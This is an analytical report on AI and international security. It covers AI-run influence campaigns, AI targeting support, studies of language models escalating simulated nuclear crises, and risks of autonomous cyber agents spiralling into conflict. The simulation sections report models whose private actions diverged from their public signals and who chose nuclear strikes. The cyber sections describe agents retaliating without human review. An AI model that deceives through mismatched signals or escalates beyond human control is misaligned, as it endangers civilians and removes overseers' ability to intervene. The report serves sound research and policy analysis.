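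Software agents can pass as people on ordinary social networks, so the number of accounts expressing an opinion is a poor measure of how many people hold it. An intelligence analyst who sees 100,000 angry posts about a border dispute needs to know whether they come from citizens, from software agents run by a foreign intelligence service or from a few enthusiasts running their own.

A platform could require proof that each user is human, but Schroeder and colleagues warn that millions of people have no identity documents, that attackers can hijack verified accounts, and that dissidents depend on anonymity. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously and reverifying them periodically to limit hijacking. Such checks would raise the cost of a large persona network, though an operator could still pay real people to lend their identities.

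### Effects between states

Foreign **elections** are the most obvious target. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to help amplify invented claims about President Maia Sandu. The same story appeared on several outlets so that each seemed to confirm the others. Agents make it practical to prepare such campaigns in many countries at once and to keep the accounts for the next vote. *The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026) describes how the pro-Russian influence network that expanded for the war in Ukraine has become a global strategic asset again. Mere suspicion that a campaign decided an election could damage the winner's authority and relations with the suspected state, although even a close result would not prove that it did. This damage could occur whether or not the campaign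 broke the legal rule against intervening in another country's affairs.

A **false report in a crisis** needs to work for only a few hours, so it matters less that the effects in the experiments faded. Suppose a journalist's cloned voice announces that troops have crossed a border, and fifty long-established local accounts post about hearing shelling. Officials would probably check with their own forces, but they might have to respond to public panic before they had an answer, which could add to the risk of escalation. During the 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran, an Iranian state-aligned operation attributed false claims to well-known Western research institutes, including RAND and Brookings. Anthropic does not report that any government believed the claims.

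**Leaders may also misread public opinion**, including in their own country. According to a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, GoLaxy publicly advertises that it analyses public sentiment for Chinese companies and the government, while in internal documents it offers to reshape that sentiment. A government that uses social media to judge a rival's willingness to fight could be measuring its own propaganda or a third state's. The teams that run these campaigns also have a reason to exaggerate their success to their superiors.

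The opposite mistake is to dismiss real opinion as foreign manipulation. Many Americans were worried about data centres and electricity prices before the Chinese accounts joined in, and those accounts had almost no audience. An American official who blamed Beijing for the complaints would be wrong about most of them, and might retaliate against China for something it had barely influenced.

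## What happens when AI advises commanders and leaders?

A commander who uses AI advice still makes the formal decision, but the software affects which options the commander sees and how much time they have to check them. The United States used such advice in 2026 to attack thousands of targets in Iran. Experiments with soldiers and cadets have not found the uncritical trust that many scholars expected, although a short experiment cannot reproduce weeks of targeting in a war. Language models can also advise leaders on whether to escalate a crisis. Their advice has varied with the deadline, the country they advise and the language they reason in, and it has often changed when researchers repeated the same question.

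### From data to decision

Suppose an air force is looking for mobile missile launchers. Its decision-support system collects satellite images, drone video and intercepted radio signals. It fuses this data by matching reports of the same object, so a heat source and a radio signal from one forest clearing may become a single suspected launcher. It ranks the suspected launchers by how likely each identification is to be correct and how much each launcher matters. For those near the top, it proposes an action, such as a strike with a particular aircraft and weapon. An officer approves or rejects the proposal.

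An error early in this chain can be hard to see at the end. If the system has combined the heat of a farm truck with a radio signal from somewhere else, the officer may see one confident identification instead of two weak clues. The officer can reject a bad proposal but cannot consider an alternative that the system never displayed. People also choose how confident the system must be in an identification to list it. Lowering that threshold from 90 to 80 per cent makes the list longer and adds mistakes, so whoever sets it may affect more lives than an officer who approves a single strike.

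Time pressure makes it harder to question the options an AI presents. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a targeting screen on which an AI highlights one building when the aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. The commander could ask for other options, but the aircraft might have to leave before anyone found them.

A high volume of targets has a similar effect. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) compares a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. One officer working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, could spend 20 hours on each of the 100 targets, but less than ten minutes on each target if there were 50 a day.

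The number of strikes matters even if every target is lawful. The laws of war permit attacks on military targets but do not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that AI weakens this practical limit. The remedies they discuss include presuming that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, and allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. However, a high-value target would be difficult to define, and either rule might encourage defenders to hide their forces among civilians.

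Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, can make an officer follow a wrong recommendation or overlook a danger because the system raised no alarm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier review which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Officers may therefore be less prepared to catch a mistake when the system is usually right.

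### Maven, Gospel and Lavender

The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it once took. These figures measure speed and staffing, not how often Maven identified targets correctly or how carefully commanders checked its output.

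In Gaza, Israel used Gospel, which mainly recommends buildings and other sites as targets, and Lavender, which searches data about people for suspected militants. According to reports quoted in the comments on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war, and many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, compared with 18,500 hours if each review took half an hour.

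Kahn and colleagues think the reports that targets were approved within seconds were probably wrong. They cite later reporting that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. If so, the most important human decision came before Lavender proposed anyone, when commanders set that level. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* states the Israeli military's principle that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. Commanders could have followed this principle under either account, so it does not establish how carefully anyone checked a particular name.

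### Do soldiers trust the machine too much?

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested this with Israeli military personnel. They built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments in which 2,015 participants decided whether to approve strikes. Some participants received information from the system and others from human intelligence officers.

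Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers than from a machine, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This is algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human judgement to a machine's advice. The gap between the groups disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detail about the information behind a recommendation. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias. According to a reader's summary on Schneier on Security, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary also approved more strikes.

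The extra detail is useful only if it is accurate. It may help an officer notice a mistake, but could also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Approving a strike in an experiment kills nobody, and people may take more care when researchers are watching. An operator who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations during a long shift might behave differently. Shereshevsky describes the work as a single study with clear limitations.

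Kahn and colleagues found that cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had better-calibrated trust in an algorithm than members of the public did. The study compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person tried to identify a military target, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change the answer. The researchers could see who gave up a correct answer because of bad advice and who kept a wrong answer despite good advice.

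Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot prove it. The cadets had volunteered for a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, and they were not yet officers. The public answered the same questions before the cadets did, so the spread of AI between the two surveys may explain part of the difference.

People can also die when users trust a system too little. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Simulations reported by the Australian Army Research Centre suggest that some users may completely disregard a system's advice.

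These studies are good reason not to assume that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests. But the volume of targets is still a problem, because even a sceptical officer with ten minutes for each target cannot do 20 hours of checking.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Militaries now use commercial language models alongside systems built for targeting, so the companies that make these models can limit military use through their terms of use. Such terms caused the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over fully autonomous killing and mass surveillance.

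*Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, a blog post by skyresearch, uses press reports to trace the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of Claude. In negotiations that began in December 2025, Anthropic agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for missile and cyber defence, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In January 2026, US forces used Claude through the software company Palantir during the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. News reports then claimed that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's use in the raid. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had done so beyond standard operating conversations.

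On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and set a deadline of 5:01 pm on 27 February. When the deadline passed without an agreement, President Trump banned Anthropic's products from government use and Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries' companies, such as Huawei. The American attack on Iran began the next day.

Both sides had understandable concerns. A military does not want to depend on a supplier that might object to an operation or withdraw its model during a war. But a model may not be reliable enough for every use the law permits, and its developer may know this better than the military does.

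A ban on fully autonomous killing does not cover a model that ranks targets for an officer to approve. If the officer has only seconds to consider each target, such a system differs little in practice from an autonomous one.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Advice on whether to escalate a war is broader than advice on a single target. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models lead rival nuclear powers in simulated crises to study how they handle decisions about escalation. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all.

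The two fictional states resembled the Cold War superpowers. One had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other had a larger army. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns that the models were told about.

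The models chose their actions from an escalation ladder of 30 options. Payne gave each option a number, but the models saw only the descriptions:

| Value | Option |
|---|---|
| -95 to -5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to the starting positions |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals, demonstrations and threats |
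| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes of increasing scale |
| 850 and 950 | Threats of a strategic nuclear attack, for example on major cities |
| 1000 | All-out nuclear war |

The simulation also included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of escalating by one to three steps, and only the side that took the action knew the escalation was unintended.

The models behaved very differently:

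| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Actions that matched the public signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Games in which it reached 450 or above | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached 850 or above | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Games in which it reached 1000 | None | 14%, both by accident | 7%, by choice |

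Claude usually did what it had signalled when the stakes were low, which built trust. When the stakes were higher, most of its actions went further than its signals. It often threatened cities but never started an all-out war. Gemini was unpredictable whether the stakes were low or high, and in one game it chose all-out war by the fourth turn.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when it had a deadline. Without one, it was restrained, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. With a deadline, it reached 450 or above in every game. In one crisis it was cautious for 18 turns, then on the 19th chose several nuclear strikes that it described as limited to military targets. An accident turned these strikes into all-out war. A government that had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have misjudged it badly.

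### Did 95 per cent of the games include nuclear use?

Accounts of the study differ on what its best-known figure, 95%, measures. In *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026), the headline applies the figure to nuclear signalling, but a quotation from Payne applies it to tactical nuclear use.

Both sides used nuclear signalling in 20 of the 21 games. In 20 games, at least one side also reached 450 or above, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns.

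However, the range from 450 upwards includes the threats at 850 and 950, so a game could count as nuclear use even if nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three times when a state made such a threat before either side had crossed the tactical threshold. Even if these came from three separate games in which no strike followed, nuclear weapons would still have been used in combat in 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent. All-out war occurred three times, and in one of those cases a state chose it.

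Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes, and after 18 per cent of those at level 450 or above. No model chose any of the eight concessions available.

The rules partly explain this result. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. In several scenarios, players were told that backing down would lead to wider losses, and in one they were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. Escalation was therefore often the best way to win the game, but a real leader would be unlikely to see gaining a province as a victory if it meant losing several cities.

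### What such games can show

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that a game played only by language models is not really a wargame. Governments run wargames to learn how people make decisions under pressure, including which information they ignore and how team members influence each other. A game between models provides evidence about models, but little about how human leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis.

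They also suggest that the models' aggression comes from their training data. Much of the published work on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and much less is about how to end a nuclear war or accept a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

Payne had answered part of this criticism in his paper two months earlier. He agrees that researchers must compare models with people before using them to study human strategy. He also points out that the three models behaved very differently when given the same briefings, so Cold War material alone cannot explain the results. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), he argues that the models' behaviour matters because models are beginning to help human strategists make decisions.

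Panda and Reddie's main objection therefore does not count against using the study to learn about AI advisers, because a government needs evidence about models for that purpose. The study has other weaknesses. The models acted as leaders trying to win, not as advisers, and skyresearch notes that no people played the same games for comparison. The study also included only 21 games, and developers have since replaced all three models with stronger ones.

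### The same question, asked again

An earlier study by Rivera and colleagues (2024) also put language models in charge of invented countries. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of those models escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Researchers have since tested newer models with real countries, different languages and many more repetitions.

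The benchmark, released in August 2026, came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and Scale AI, the contractor for the US military's Thunderforge project. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying the country receiving advice and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

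In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. Models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference is not necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

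The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked once would not know that asking again could produce a different answer. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often.

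In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a fictional nuclear power in the last round of a game against a country that could not retaliate. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent ran each of three scenarios 30 times per model in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, changing only the language of the prompt.

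When the nuclear power was winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it recommended a launch in 93 per cent of the English runs and 17 per cent of the Japanese ones. When only a launch could avoid defeat, the language made little difference, with rates of 97 per cent in English and 90 per cent in Japanese.

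Touchent then told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in, using the scenario in which its side was winning easily:

| Language of the prompt | Language of the reasoning | Launches recommended |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 93% |
| Japanese | English | 80% |
| English | Japanese | 37% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 7% |

The language of the reasoning therefore mattered more than the language of the question. When Claude reasoned in Japanese, it often raised moral costs and civilian lives unprompted. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, which has many words for the victims and remains of the atomic bombings, may have influenced this, but could not inspect the training data to check. Telling Claude to write its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, so small changes in procedure can matter as much as a change of language.

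Using Japanese is not a reliable safeguard. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language. In the scenario where its side was winning easily, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended a launch in 53 per cent of runs in English, 13 per cent in Japanese, and 100 per cent in French and Portuguese.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, with very different results:

| Study | Task | GPT-5.2's result |
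|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | Reached 450 or above in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state for up to 20 turns | Reached 450 or above in 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent, in English | Recommend the last move against a defenceless opponent | Nuclear launch in 100% of runs |

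The task clearly affected the results at least as much as the choice of model. The results also differ partly because one study counted games and another counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or 32 decisions across both sides. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 48 per cent of games would include it, since 1 − 0.98^32 ≈ 0.48. A 9 per cent chance would raise that to 95 per cent. A model that seems safe in single answers could therefore be dangerous if leaders followed its advice at every step of a long crisis.

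Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a leader who honours that promise can still act on a poor recommendation from an AI system.

### Where AI advice could help

AI could warn leaders earlier by detecting patterns across thousands of images and messages, more than any one analyst would read. It could also suggest options that a tired staff had overlooked. Panda and Reddie propose using language models in wargames to help human players think through how an adversary might respond, and a real crisis team could use them the same way.

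The experiments suggest ways to get these benefits with less risk. As in the West Point study, officers could record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, so that a disagreement prompts a second look. A system could show the evidence behind a recommendation, which made the Israeli participants evaluate it more thoughtfully. Staff could also ask a model the same question several times in different words and show a leader all the answers. On the Vincennes, a rule requiring the crew to explain why they disagreed with the combat system might have saved the airliner, although it would have taken time.

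These precautions take up some of the time that AI saves, and commanders may prefer to use that time for more strikes. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, an essay from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that militaries have less opportunity for real deliberation when they measure success by the speed and scale of targeting. A warning that arrives ten minutes earlier gives a leader time to call the other side, but the leader may lose those minutes if the rival's systems have also become faster.

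## Could software agents turn an incident into a war?

Software agents could make an incident between states spread faster and misunderstandings more common, but they would probably start a war only if the states were already close to one. No publicly known cyber operation has caused a war between states, and people still decide whether to launch missiles. The greatest danger is that an agent gets into a computer system that supports nuclear weapons during a crisis between nuclear powers.

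Few governments would choose war over a hacked network, so most of the risk comes from unplanned escalation. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, calls escalation inadvertent if a state causes it without expecting to, usually by crossing a rival's threshold. Escalation is accidental if it results from a mistake or an unauthorised action. Agents could contribute by responding too fast for people to review, by reacting to a rival's agents, by spying in a way that looks like preparation for an attack, and by intruding into systems that conventional and nuclear forces share.

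### Responses too fast for people to review

Suppose a military command uses an agent to defend its networks. In a crisis the agent raises 1,000 alarms an hour, and an officer needs five minutes to judge each one. Reviewing them all would take about 83 officers working without a break. The command has ten, so it lets the agent act on most alarms without approval. It sets rules in advance that allow actions such as blocking an address, cutting off an infected computer or disabling the server that an attack seems to come from.

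People still decide how the agent will respond, but they do so before they know who will attack or why. An officer might notice that a suspicious server belongs to a hospital in a neutral country, or that the other side agreed to a truce an hour ago. The agent can take such facts into account only if it has access to them and its rules leave room for judgement.

Most automatic responses stay inside the defender's own network, where a mistake does not harm another state. The risk of escalation comes mainly from letting software act on foreign computers, as the alleged MonsterMind programme might have done. A government could require a person to approve any action outside its own networks and still keep most of the benefits of fast defence, though the attacker might move to another server before approval arrived.

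### Rival agents that react to each other

Suppose two states both allow their agents to disable foreign servers that seem to be the source of an attack. One state's agent disables such a server, which the other state was using for routine spying. The other state's agent treats the loss as an attack and disables two servers in return. To the first agent, this looks like proof of the attack it was guarding against. The conflict has escalated even though both agents followed their instructions and neither government decided to fight.

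Trading programs produced a spiral like this in the American stock market on 6 May 2010. The market was already nervous about economic news from Europe when one firm used a program to sell 75,000 contracts whose value follows the stock market. The program had no limits on price or time, and the contracts were worth over $4 billion (Chilton, 2010, *Crash Cart*). Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, explains how the program changed the behaviour of other traders, including firms whose algorithms trade in fractions of a second. These algorithms began selling more than they bought as the market fell. Outstanding offers to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts that morning to about 1,000.

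Between 2:42 and 2:47 pm the Dow Jones index lost 573 points, or about 5.5 per cent. It then regained 543 points in roughly a minute and a half, according to Schapiro's *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010). Shares in Procter & Gamble, a large maker of household goods, were briefly down 36 per cent.

People also contributed to the crash. Many firms told Berman and his colleagues at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, that they had stopped trading because they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or the result of a data fault. Officials who saw dozens of military systems fail at once would have a similar doubt, but a government that suspects an attack cannot withdraw from the crisis for an hour, as a trader can from the market.

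Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses the crash to explain the idea of a "flash war". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described it as a set of interactions so fast that people struggle to control the escalation. According to a summary by Rodriguez, he expects AI to be adopted fastest in cyberwarfare, which already happens at machine speed.

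### Where the comparison with markets fails

The most important difference between stock markets and battlefields, as Scharre points out in CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), is that regulators can take a stock offline if its price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no such fail-safe.

 

States might be able to build such fail-safes, and the events of 2010 show how well a pause can work and what it requires. The contracts traded on an exchange run by CME Group, whose system automatically stopped trading for five seconds. The price of the contracts then stopped falling, but share prices on other exchanges continued to drop. Regulators later introduced a five-minute pause for any major stock that moved more than 10 per cent in five minutes.

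The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes similar circuit breakers for military AI, but a state can build them only into its own agents. If it expects its rival's agents to keep attacking, it has a strong reason to leave its own running. One-sided pauses also worked badly in trading, according to Berman, because many firms had their own, which began at different times and worked in different ways.

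Markets also have common authorities that can decide which trades stand. After the crash, the exchanges agreed on a standard and cancelled trades made at absurd prices in 326 securities. No authority can cancel a cyberattack, and rivals may not even agree on what happened. A low share price also attracts buyers, which helps the price recover, whereas damage to a rival's networks does nothing to restore trust.

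In another respect the comparison exaggerates the danger. Trading programs can all see the same prices and trade at any moment, whereas a cyber attacker usually needs access that it prepared earlier, and the victim may not notice the attack for months. Lohn considers the idea that cyber conflict moves at network speed in individual engagements but more slowly at the strategic level. Agents in a fast exchange might therefore run out of prepared targets within minutes, although this limit would be weaker for agents that can find new flaws by themselves.

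### Richardson's model of a spiral

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, developed a simple model of arms races that shows when mutual reactions die down and when they run away. Let *x* be one state's level of hostile activity and *y* its rival's:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is how fast a state's hostility is changing. The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other. The numbers *a* and *b* measure restraint, such as the burden of continuing or the fear of war. The higher a state's hostility, the more restraint pulls it down. The last terms, *g* and *h*, are grievances that would exist even if the rival did nothing.

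Hostility settles only if *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning that restraint outweighs reaction. Suppose that *a*, *b*, *g* and *h* are all 1, *k* equals *l*, and both sides start from zero. Their hostility stays equal, so both equations reduce to dx/dt = (k − 1)x + 1. If *k* and *l* are 0.8, both sides settle at 5, where 0.2x = 1. If they are 1.1, dx/dt = 0.1x + 1, so growth never stops. Hostility eventually doubles about every 7 cycles, since ln 2 / 0.1 ≈ 6.9. A cycle is the model's unit of time, roughly how long a state takes to notice an action and respond.

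| Cycles passed | Hostility if k = l = 0.8 | Hostility if k = l = 1.1 | Time if a cycle is a day | Time if a cycle is a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.8 | 10 | 1 week | 7 minutes |
| 14 | 4.7 | 31 | 2 weeks | 14 minutes |
| 28 | 5.0 | 154 | 4 weeks | 28 minutes |

Shortening the cycle from a day to a minute leaves people far less time to stop runaway hostility, although it does not change whether hostility settles or runs away. An escalation that takes four weeks with daily cycles takes 28 minutes with one-minute cycles. Four weeks is long enough for ambassadors to meet and for leaders to change their orders, but 28 minutes may be too short to find out what is happening.

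This holds only if reaction and restraint speed up together. Agents might speed up retaliation while restraint still depends on a phone call between leaders. If *k* and *l* each doubled from 0.8 to 1.6 and restraint stayed the same, *kl* would rise from 0.64 to 2.56, and a rivalry that used to settle would keep escalating. A rule that makes agents stand down as soon as the other side's attacks stop would have the opposite effect.

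The model is much simpler than a real conflict. It reduces hostility to one number, sets no upper limit on it, and uses values that nobody has measured for cyber operations. Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. Leaders often do stop to think, but an agent with standing orders to retaliate might not.

### Spying that looks like preparation for an attack

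Even without automatic retaliation, an intrusion can frighten a government into escalating. A security dilemma arises when a state's efforts to protect itself make another state feel threatened. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) applies this idea to hacking, arguing that two states that mean each other no harm may still break into each other's networks because neither trusts the other.

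A review in Lawfare summarizes his argument. A state that wants the option of a cyberattack has to enter its rival's networks well in advance. A state that wants only to defend itself also gains from entering them, because it can learn which tools its rival is preparing. A rival that discovers the intruder has to guess whether the other state wants the option to attack or only to defend itself.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a government that discovers an intrusion may dismiss it as a precaution, or it may conclude that an attack is coming and try to strike first. Its conclusion is likely to depend on how much it trusts the intruding state, how important the network is and how dangerous it considers intrusions in general. In a crisis, distrust of the other state and the importance of the network would probably make it more inclined to expect an attack.

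During a crisis, investigators may not have time to work out what a piece of malware can do, as Acton (2020) points out in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*. Even if they show that it can only copy files, the intruder could use the same security flaw to install destructive malware.

Agents could make this problem worse by carrying out more intrusions. They also leave noisy traces, so victims may discover a larger share of those intrusions. Specialised malware gives investigators some evidence of its purpose, whereas an agent with general tools can either copy or delete a file, depending on its next instruction. However, a defender's agents could analyse an intrusion faster than people can, which would help a government willing to wait for the answer.

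### Systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces

A mistaken guess matters most when the network relates to nuclear weapons. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) examines command, communication and intelligence systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Entanglement refers to this overlap between nuclear and non-nuclear systems, and to the growing ability of non-nuclear weapons to threaten nuclear ones.

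Suppose two nuclear powers are fighting a conventional war, and one of them hacks a satellite network to hide its aircraft and ordinary missiles. The other state relies on the same satellites to warn of a nuclear attack. Its officers see the warning system fail and cannot tell why. They may fear that their nuclear forces are about to be attacked, so they move mobile missiles out of their bases. The first state sees the missiles moving and may conclude that its rival is preparing to launch them.

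Acton describes three ways a state could wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces were under threat. It could mistake spying for an attack, find malware that had spread by accident from a conventional system to a nuclear one, or blame its opponent for a third party's operation. In the most extreme case, a government that expected to lose its nuclear weapons might use some of them first, more likely to frighten its opponent into backing down than to disarm it.

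Fear of a cyberattack may be enough to cause this reaction. A good attack on a command system might leave no trace until someone tried to use the system, so a government could still suspect one after finding no evidence. It might also blame hackers for a fault in an old component. Acton warns that fear might also lead states in peacetime to remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised launches, in case hackers used them to block an authorised one, or to let junior officers launch weapons if communications fail.

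States with an advantage over a rival's nuclear network may also be tempted to use that advantage. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites wargames by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, in which many players who could exploit a cyber flaw in their opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. These were people playing a game, but their choices show that people do not always hold back, even when no AI is making the decision.

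Ee and colleagues do not expect highly autonomous agents to make states more willing to start a nuclear war deliberately. They are concerned about accidents, for two reasons. Agents would make attacks on military systems cheaper and therefore more frequent, which would create more chances to affect the wrong system. Agents can also fail in ways their operators understand less well than the failures of ordinary malware, and a government under pressure might deploy them anyway.

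They consider attacks on banks or hospitals less likely to lead to nuclear war, because governments would usually have time to calm the situation. A state that deliberately wrecked a power grid would probably have prepared for war already. An intrusion near a nuclear command system could leave less time, because a missile fired from Russia can reach the United States in about 25 minutes, and leaders may feel they have to decide before it lands. States with poor intelligence about a rival's networks are more likely to hit such a system by mistake, and criminals may have neither the knowledge nor the incentive to avoid it.

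The risk may also be limited. American commanders have called the cyber threat to their current nuclear command systems fairly minimal, partly because much of the equipment is old and poorly connected. Modernisation will weaken this protection as militaries add connections and share more data between conventional and nuclear forces. Acton also doubts that a cyberattack could permanently disable a nuclear arsenal. He compares the most it could realistically do to pressing a pause button, because states have several command systems and could find other ways to send orders.

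### The pressure to deploy agents early

A different cycle may lead states to use agents before they can control them well. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) describes a "control deficit", a widening gap between what agents can do and people's ability to govern them. Technical weaknesses make operators distrust agents, so militaries delay using them and gain too little experience to write good rules. Meanwhile, rivals adopt the same technology, which pressures everyone to deploy agents despite the unsolved problems.

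This cycle runs over months or years and involves no retaliation, so it is not a flash war, but it could make one more likely by putting less reliable agents on both sides. In Richardson's model, the cycle might raise *k* and *l* if states gave their agents broad permission to retaliate, and lower *a* and *b* if nobody had built a dependable way to stop those agents.

The argument comes from discussions among researchers at the US Army's cyber institute, not from measurements. It also assumes that adversaries face no similar limits on adopting agents. But a rival government also has reason to be cautious, since an unreliable agent could damage its networks or start a war it does not want. GPT-6.2 Astra's success against a hardened network shows that some of the technical weaknesses have shrunk since the paper's examples, but greater skill does not make an agent's choices easier to predict.

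### Why cyber conflict has rarely spread

States have spied on and sabotaged each other's networks for decades, and these conflicts have rarely spread beyond cyberspace. No government treated even NotPetya as a reason to go to war with Russia. Cyberattacks have accompanied wars, as in Ukraine in 2022, but there Russia had already decided to invade. Lohn suggests that cyber conflict escalates within cyberspace "but not yet out of it". He also cites the idea that cyber operations may relieve pressure by giving states a way to hurt each other without physical force.

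Lonergan and Lonergan, in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, argue that secrecy helps explain this record. A victim that can plausibly say it does not know who attacked it has more freedom to wait. States are also reluctant to launch attacks that would lose them the intelligence they collect through hacked networks. But the book identifies a narrow exception, in which cyber operations could cause inadvertent escalation because conventional and nuclear systems depend on each other and on digital technology.

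Past cyber operations are good evidence that most such operations do not cause wars, but weaker evidence of what would happen if there were many more of them. Suppose states had carried out 1,000 serious operations without a war. The risk from each might be practically zero, but even if it were 0.3 per cent, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no war (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). If agents enabled states to carry out 1,000 such operations every year, that risk would mean an average of three wars a year. The true risk is probably far lower, but a record of human-led operations is not enough to determine how much lower it would be for agents.

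*Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (2025) leaves open whether the spread of autonomous cyber capabilities will lead to more small skirmishes or destabilising conflicts between major powers. That depends partly on which causes of restraint remain when agents carry out the operations.

### Which restraints survive delegation?

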